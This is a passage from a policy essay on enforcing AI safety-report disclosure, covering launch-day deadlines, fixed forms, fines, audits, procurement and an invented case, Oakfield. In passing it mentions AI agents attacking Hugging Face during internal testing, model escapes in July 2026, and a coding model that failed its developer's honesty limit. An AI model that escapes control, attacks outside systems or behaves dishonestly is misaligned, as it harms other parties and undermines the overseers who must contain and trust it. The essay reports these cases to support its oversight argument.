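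The tracker also needs reports in a fixed form, and Reuel and colleagues show that developers are far from providing them. Their monitoring tool covers 5,816 models and more than 100,000 results from safety and other tests. For 96.5% of the results, the published record lacked at least one basic setting that another team would need to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outside group had reported the same test, the outside groups gave 16.6% of these settings and the developers gave none. For 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a test, only one party had reported results, so readers can seldom compare a developer's figure with anyone else's.

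Reuel and colleagues' software extracts what it can from existing documents, because forms filled in by hand have not caught on. A volunteer project can do little else, but a regulator can require a form, as ClinicalTrials.gov does. The Illinois text moves toward this by requiring machine-readable summaries of risk assessments.

The form could be short. For each type of danger, the company would state whether it tested the model, when the tests ended, which threshold applied, whether the model crossed it, who outside the company took part, and what the company has withheld. A blank box next to "biological weapons" is much easier to spot than a missing paragraph in a 90-page card.

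Some of this could work for voluntary promises too. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them, and that companies report publicly on their progress, for example after six months. Six months would suit a promise to write a safety framework, but it is far too long for a report on a model.

### Deadlines

Deadlines seem to have some effect even without penalties. Trial registrations peaked around the journal editors' deadline, and American sponsors' submissions of results rose steeply as the due date approached, although the FDA had never fined anyone. The Seoul promise to report on models had no deadline to prompt companies.

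For AI, the clearest trigger for a disclosure deadline is the first day the public can use the model, whatever the company calls the release. Limited releases are harder to set a deadline for. SB 53 arguably requires a public report as soon as outside partners start using a model, which could discourage a company from letting security experts fix flaws before the public gets access. The company could instead send its results privately to the partners and the regulator, then publish them when the model is released to the public.

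Model updates need a reporting rule that companies can't interpret for themselves. California and Illinois let a developer's own framework define when a modification is large enough to need a new report. A stricter rule would require a new report whenever the company advertises a substantial gain in ability or its tests put the model closer to a danger threshold. Google's upgraded Deep Think scored more than twice as high on a reasoning test as Gemini 3 Pro, the model Google said it ran on. Under the stricter rule, Google would have had trouble arguing that it didn't owe a new report. For minor changes, one page stating which old results still apply would be enough.

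A deadline tied to a model's release can't cover models that a company uses only internally, like those OpenAI was testing when its agents attacked Hugging Face. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made companies publish their assessments of the risks from internal use. Legislators replaced that requirement with confidential summaries, according to a committee analysis from the California Legislature.

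The latest attempt to regulate internal use is Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), introduced in California on 7 December. It would require developers to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk both before using it internally and before releasing it. They would have to report a critical safety incident within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk, and the definition of such an incident would expand to cover escapes like those of July 2026. State-assigned evaluators would work inside the largest developers. The bill is at the start of the legislative process, so its terms may change a great deal.

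A deadline should also allow limited extensions. The European code allows up to 15 business days under certain conditions, which seems about right. Trial auditors in Europe couldn't see which sponsors had extensions, so they couldn't tell who had broken the rules. An AI regulator should publish each extension and the reason for it. The extra time should be for writing up results, since a company that hasn't finished its tests shouldn't be releasing the model.

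### What a late report would cost

A trial one year overdue would cost its sponsor $3.65 million at $10,000 a day. The maximum has risen with inflation to $15,107 a day, according to Mondaq's *FDA sends notices to more than 2200 sponsors*. At that rate, the total would be about $5.5 million.

However, those figures count from the due date, while the FDA's daily fine can cover only the days after the agency has notified the sponsor, according to RAPS's description of the FDA's penalty guidance. Without daily fines, the statutory maximum is $10,000 for all the violations in one proceeding. The daily fines apply only if results are still missing 30 days after the Notice of Noncompliance, according to McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*. A sponsor could therefore ignore its deadline for a year, post its results four weeks after a Notice, and owe at most $10,000. If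 an AI law copied this design, a company could publish every safety report 22 days late and never pay a daily fine.

If the fine instead ran from the deadline, its expected cost would be the amount multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. The FDA has sent about ten Notices in total, and in March 2026 it wrote to sponsors about more than 3,000 trials with apparent problems. If every Notice had led to a $3.65 million fine, the chance of a fine would have been roughly one in 300 and the expected cost about $12,000. But the FDA has fined nobody, so a sponsor judging by the FDA's record would expect to pay nothing.

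The size of the fine was never the main problem. Fagan's proposal to pay small trials up to $5,000 for each upload gives a rough idea of what reporting costs. If it costs $5,000, a sponsor that cared only about money should report if it thought the chance of a $3.65 million fine was greater than 1 in 730.

The size of the fine matters more for AI companies. At $10,000 a day, a report 22 days late would cost $220,000. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in that much in about two and a half minutes, and SB 53's maximum of $1 million in under eleven minutes. The European maximum, 3% of turnover, would be $1.5 billion, or about eleven days' revenue.

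| Case | Largest fine | Expected cost at 1 chance in 2 | At 1 in 10 | At 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial results 365 days late, at $10,000 a day | $3.65 million | $1.83 million | $365,000 | $36,500 |
| Safety report 22 days late, at $10,000 a day | $220,000 | $110,000 | $22,000 | $2,200 |
| One violation of SB 53 | $1 million | $500,000 | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Safety report 22 days late, at the $250,000 a day in the Schatz–Warner bill | $5.5 million | $2.75 million | $550,000 | $55,000 |
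| EU maximum for a company with $50 billion in turnover | $1.5 billion | $750 million | $150 million | $15 million |

A one-in-a-thousand chance of the maximum European fine, $1.5 billion, has an expected cost of $1.5 million, which is more than a company would pay if it were certain to be fined under SB 53. But a regulator is unlikely to demand $1.5 billion for a report that is three weeks late, and a company will discount a threat that looks too large to use. The NIH, for example, could have cut off a whole university's grants over one missing result and never did. The realistic European figure is therefore the fine the AI Office would actually impose for a late report, which nobody knows yet.

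Whether a fine is large enough also depends on what the company gains by being late. If the delay only saves it from assigning a few more people to write the report, a fairly certain $1 million fine would probably change its mind. If reporting on time would mean postponing the launch, that fine is far too small. If a new model adds just 1% to the revenue of a company earning $50 billion a year, launching it 22 days sooner is worth about $30 million.

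California considered larger penalties. SB 53's maximum was $10 million until legislators cut it to $1 million, according to the committee analysis. The vetoed SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for repeat violations, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. For a model with computing costs of $500 million, the 10% maximum would be $50 million. Gallagher thinks $1 million does little to deter companies of this size. Legislators could keep the $1 million maximum but count each late day as a separate violation, which would make the maximum for 22 days $22 million.

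These figures don't account for embarrassment. Europe's largest drug companies reported nearly all their trials even though they faced no fines. An AI company might fear a public finding that it broke a safety law more than the fine itself.

### An enforcer that acts

The FDA attributed its lack of fines partly to a shortage of staff and the work each fine takes. The Illinois text addresses both problems. Large developers share the cost of administering the law, so the state agency doesn't have to compete with other public services for money. The agency can also, after notice and a hearing, fine a company $1,000 a day on its own for failing to file its disclosure statement.

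The state didn't extend this simpler procedure to safety reports. If a report is late, the attorney general has to sue, and can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million after that. It would make more sense to use the simpler procedure for easily checked facts, such as whether a report was on the website on launch day, and save lawsuits for disputes about its contents. The daily penalty would have to be much higher than $1,000, because at that rate a report 22 days late would incur only $22,000.

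Speed is a separate problem. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argued in 2025 that reporting and verification may be too slow when a catastrophe is close, so any federal law should give experts emergency powers. Bauer-Kahan's bill would let California's Office of Emergency Services order a company to contain an incident or disclose information about it. An order to publish a specific missing test result might matter more to the public than a fine a year later.

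A regulator could also avoid having to decide on a penalty by holding a company's money until it reports. Britain's Health Technology Assessment programme holds back part of each research grant until the final report arrives. An AI regulator could similarly take a deposit when a company registers a model and return it when the report is complete. The regulator would not need to act if the report was late, because the company would have to finish it to get its money back.

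### Government customers and cloud hosts

Governments that buy AI can put pressure on the companies that sell it. California state agencies have access to Anthropic's Claude, and the state now requires AI vendors seeking contracts to address risks such as bias, civil rights violations and harmful content, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). A state could also require these vendors to keep their safety reports up to date.

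The condition has to be narrow, or officials won't apply it. If one late report meant cancelling every contract with a company, thousands of civil servants would lose a tool they use every day, and the government would hesitate as the NIH did. A better rule would let agencies keep the model they already have but stop them from moving to the new one until its report is complete. Government sales are probably a small part of a big developer's revenue, so the direct loss would be modest, but agencies could refuse the new model from the first day without going to court.

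Cloud companies, which rent out the computers that many models run on, could help enforce disclosure, as journals do for clinical trials. Before listing a new model, they could ask for a link to its safety report, which would take a minute to check. This would work best on developers that depend on cloud companies to reach customers.

The leading developers depend less on hosts, because they also sell through their own websites and apps. The journals' experience is discouraging, since most of the trials that *The BMJ* had flagged for breaking its registration rule were published elsewhere. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the largest hosts, also develop models themselves and have invested in other developers, so they would be judging rivals and partners. If they agreed to refuse a competitor's model, they could face antitrust complaints, unless a law required the check.

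### Lawsuits over misleading statements

Consumer-protection law already forbids companies to deceive customers, and California's attorney general has accused OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards. In the United States, investors in publicly traded companies can also sue over a false statement that mattered to the share price, though they generally have to show that the company knew it was false or was reckless, and that they lost money as a result. Damages can be far larger than $1 million.

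These laws punish false statements but mostly don't punish silence, so they are poorly suited to late reports. OpenAI's claim that it did "rigorous safety testing" on Deep Research may well have been true. Google's statement that the UK AI Security Institute tests its models was accurate, though it omitted how late the institute received Gemini 2.5 Pro. A company that fears lawsuits may also tell the public less.

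The threat would be more useful if companies had to answer specific questions. Editors at *The BMJ* checked the dates and could tell that many authors' answers about registration were wrong. If a senior executive had to sign a statement that the company finished its tests before launch and that outsiders had access by a given date, a false statement would be much easier to prove than a misleading impression.

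### Independent audits

Self-assessment doesn't seem to have improved the chemical industry's record, but an outside audit at least led the NIH to change how it follows up missing trial results.

Illinois will be the first state to require annual audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028. Under the bill, the auditor can't have a financial stake in the company or be paid based on its findings. It can read unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the act. The auditor reports on whether the company has "substantially complied" and explains any serious departures from the law. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

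An annual audit comes too late to fix a missing report, because the model may have been replaced by then. It is better suited to finding omissions in a report, since only someone with access to internal records can discover that a company ran a test and didn't report the result.

Legislators elsewhere have hesitated to require audits. Industry lobbying helped to remove an audit requirement from New York's law, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). An early draft of SB 53 delayed its audits until 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to the California State Assembly. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws to build up that industry. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors and rules on their independence. As StateScoop describes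 them, the laws regulate auditors but do not require developers to hire them.

Audits may also make companies more guarded. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) warns developers that an audit could become a roadmap for regulators and evidence in court. It advises them to review the role of legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers confidential. If companies send their most worrying safety analysis through lawyers, auditors may see less of it.

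### Objections to enforcement

**Deadlines can produce thin reports.** Some European trial sponsors uploaded documents that contained no results, and Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was short. But that card was also late, while Google published a far longer report on Gemini 4 Argon on time, so extra time doesn't seem to make a report thorough. A fixed form is a better safeguard, provided the regulator counts a report as published only when every required field has an answer. Someone would also have to check the answers. The American trial register already pays for such reviews, and they should cost much less for a register of a few dozen models.

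**Penalties lead companies to promise less.** There is good evidence for this: Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a vaguer document for legal purposes alongside a more detailed voluntary policy. Auditors wouldn't solve the problem because, as Gallagher points out, a company can write rules that make its own audit easy to pass.

One reply is to fine companies only for breaking rules that apply to everyone, such as the launch-day deadline and the fixed form, and to leave their more ambitious promises to public criticism. A company would then gain nothing by weakening its voluntary policy. But xAI, for example, would face no fine for releasing a coding model that failed the company's own honesty limit.

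Gallagher would rather have someone else write the standards. She compares AI with financial auditing, in which an independent board writes the accounting rules and a federal regulator oversees it. She also cites Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark's proposal for "regulatory markets", in which the government sets the outcomes and licensed private bodies compete to develop ways of achieving them. Developers might choose the most lenient body, so the government would have to be willing to withdraw licences. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey defends mandatory transparency as the right place to start, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. He may be right about technical standards, but a rule about when a report is due and which questions it must answer would go out of date much more slowly.

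**Publication can reveal dangerous detail.** A full account of how a model helped to design a pathogen should stay private. Illinois and California let companies redact such details if they explain the redaction, and in Illinois an auditor will also be able to read the original. On a fixed form, a company could state, without describing the test, that it tested for help with biological weapons and that the model stayed below its threshold. The need to withhold a dangerous passage doesn't justify publishing the rest three weeks late.

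**Disclosure rules are hardest on small developers.** In the trial audits, sponsors with few trials had the worst records, partly because they had no staff to handle reporting. The state laws address this by reserving their heaviest duties for companies with revenue above $500 million. Bauer-Kahan would instead set the threshold at $100 million a year in spending on frontier AI research and development, which would cover a well-funded start-up that has no customers yet. Such a start-up can afford to hire someone to do the reporting. Fines are a greater worry. The European maximum is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with turnover below €500 million could be fined up to €15 million, which could ruin a small one. A maximum based only on a percentage of turnover would be fairer.

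### One release, day by day

The following example combines these remedies. No government has adopted the whole scheme, and the company is invented.

Oakfield has annual revenue of $50 billion. The law requires it to complete a standard form and publish a safety report on the first day the public can use a new model. Before launch, it can request one 15-business-day extension if it publishes a short table of results on launch day. If Oakfield misses its deadline, the regulator can, after a hearing, fine it $250,000 a day, the rate in the Schatz–Warner bill, from the deadline until the form is complete. Government agencies can't adopt the model while anything is missing.

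| Day | What happens | Fine so far |
|---|---|---|
| –30 | Oakfield registers the model before its final safety tests. The regulator seals the entry. | – |
| –10 | Selected security firms get the model. Oakfield sends them and the regulator its results so far. | – |
| 0 | Oakfield opens the model to all its free users as a "preview", with no report and no request for an extension. The register entry becomes public. | $0 |
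| 1 | The tracker marks the report as late and emails Oakfield's named contact. Government agencies can't switch to the model. | $250,000 |
| 3 | Oakfield replies that previews don't need reports. The regulator answers that only public access matters and sends a formal notice. | $750,000 |
| 22 | Oakfield publishes six pages and leaves the fields on cyberattacks and biological weapons blank. The tracker changes the entry to "incomplete". | $5.5 million |
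| 34 | Oakfield publishes the full report and completes the form. Agencies can now adopt the model. | $8.5 million |
| 45 | The regulator proposes a fine. Oakfield has 30 days to ask for a hearing. | $8.5 million |
| 75 | Oakfield hasn't asked for a hearing, so the fine becomes final. | $8.5 million |

The fine equals about an hour and a half of Oakfield's revenue. If Oakfield had expected the regulator to follow through only one time in ten, the expected cost on launch day would have been $850,000, or nine minutes' revenue. A hearing and appeals could also delay payment until after the model had been replaced. The public listing and the block on government use don't depend on the outcome of the hearing or appeals, because both take effect on day 1.

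Oakfield could have paid much less by requesting the extension and publishing the short table at launch. The full report would then have been due on day 21, assuming a Monday launch and no public holidays. Oakfield would have paid 13 days of fines, or $3.25 million, if it finished on day 34, and nothing if it finished on time.

Some months later, the annual auditor reads Oakfield's internal records and finds out when the cyberattack tests ended. If they ended five days before launch, Oakfield had the results and held them back. If they ended on day 15, Oakfield released the model to the public before knowing how dangerous it was. The daily fine is the same in both cases. In the second, the attorney general would also have grounds to sue if Oakfield's framework promised to finish testing before release, or if its spokesperson said on launch day that the tests were complete.
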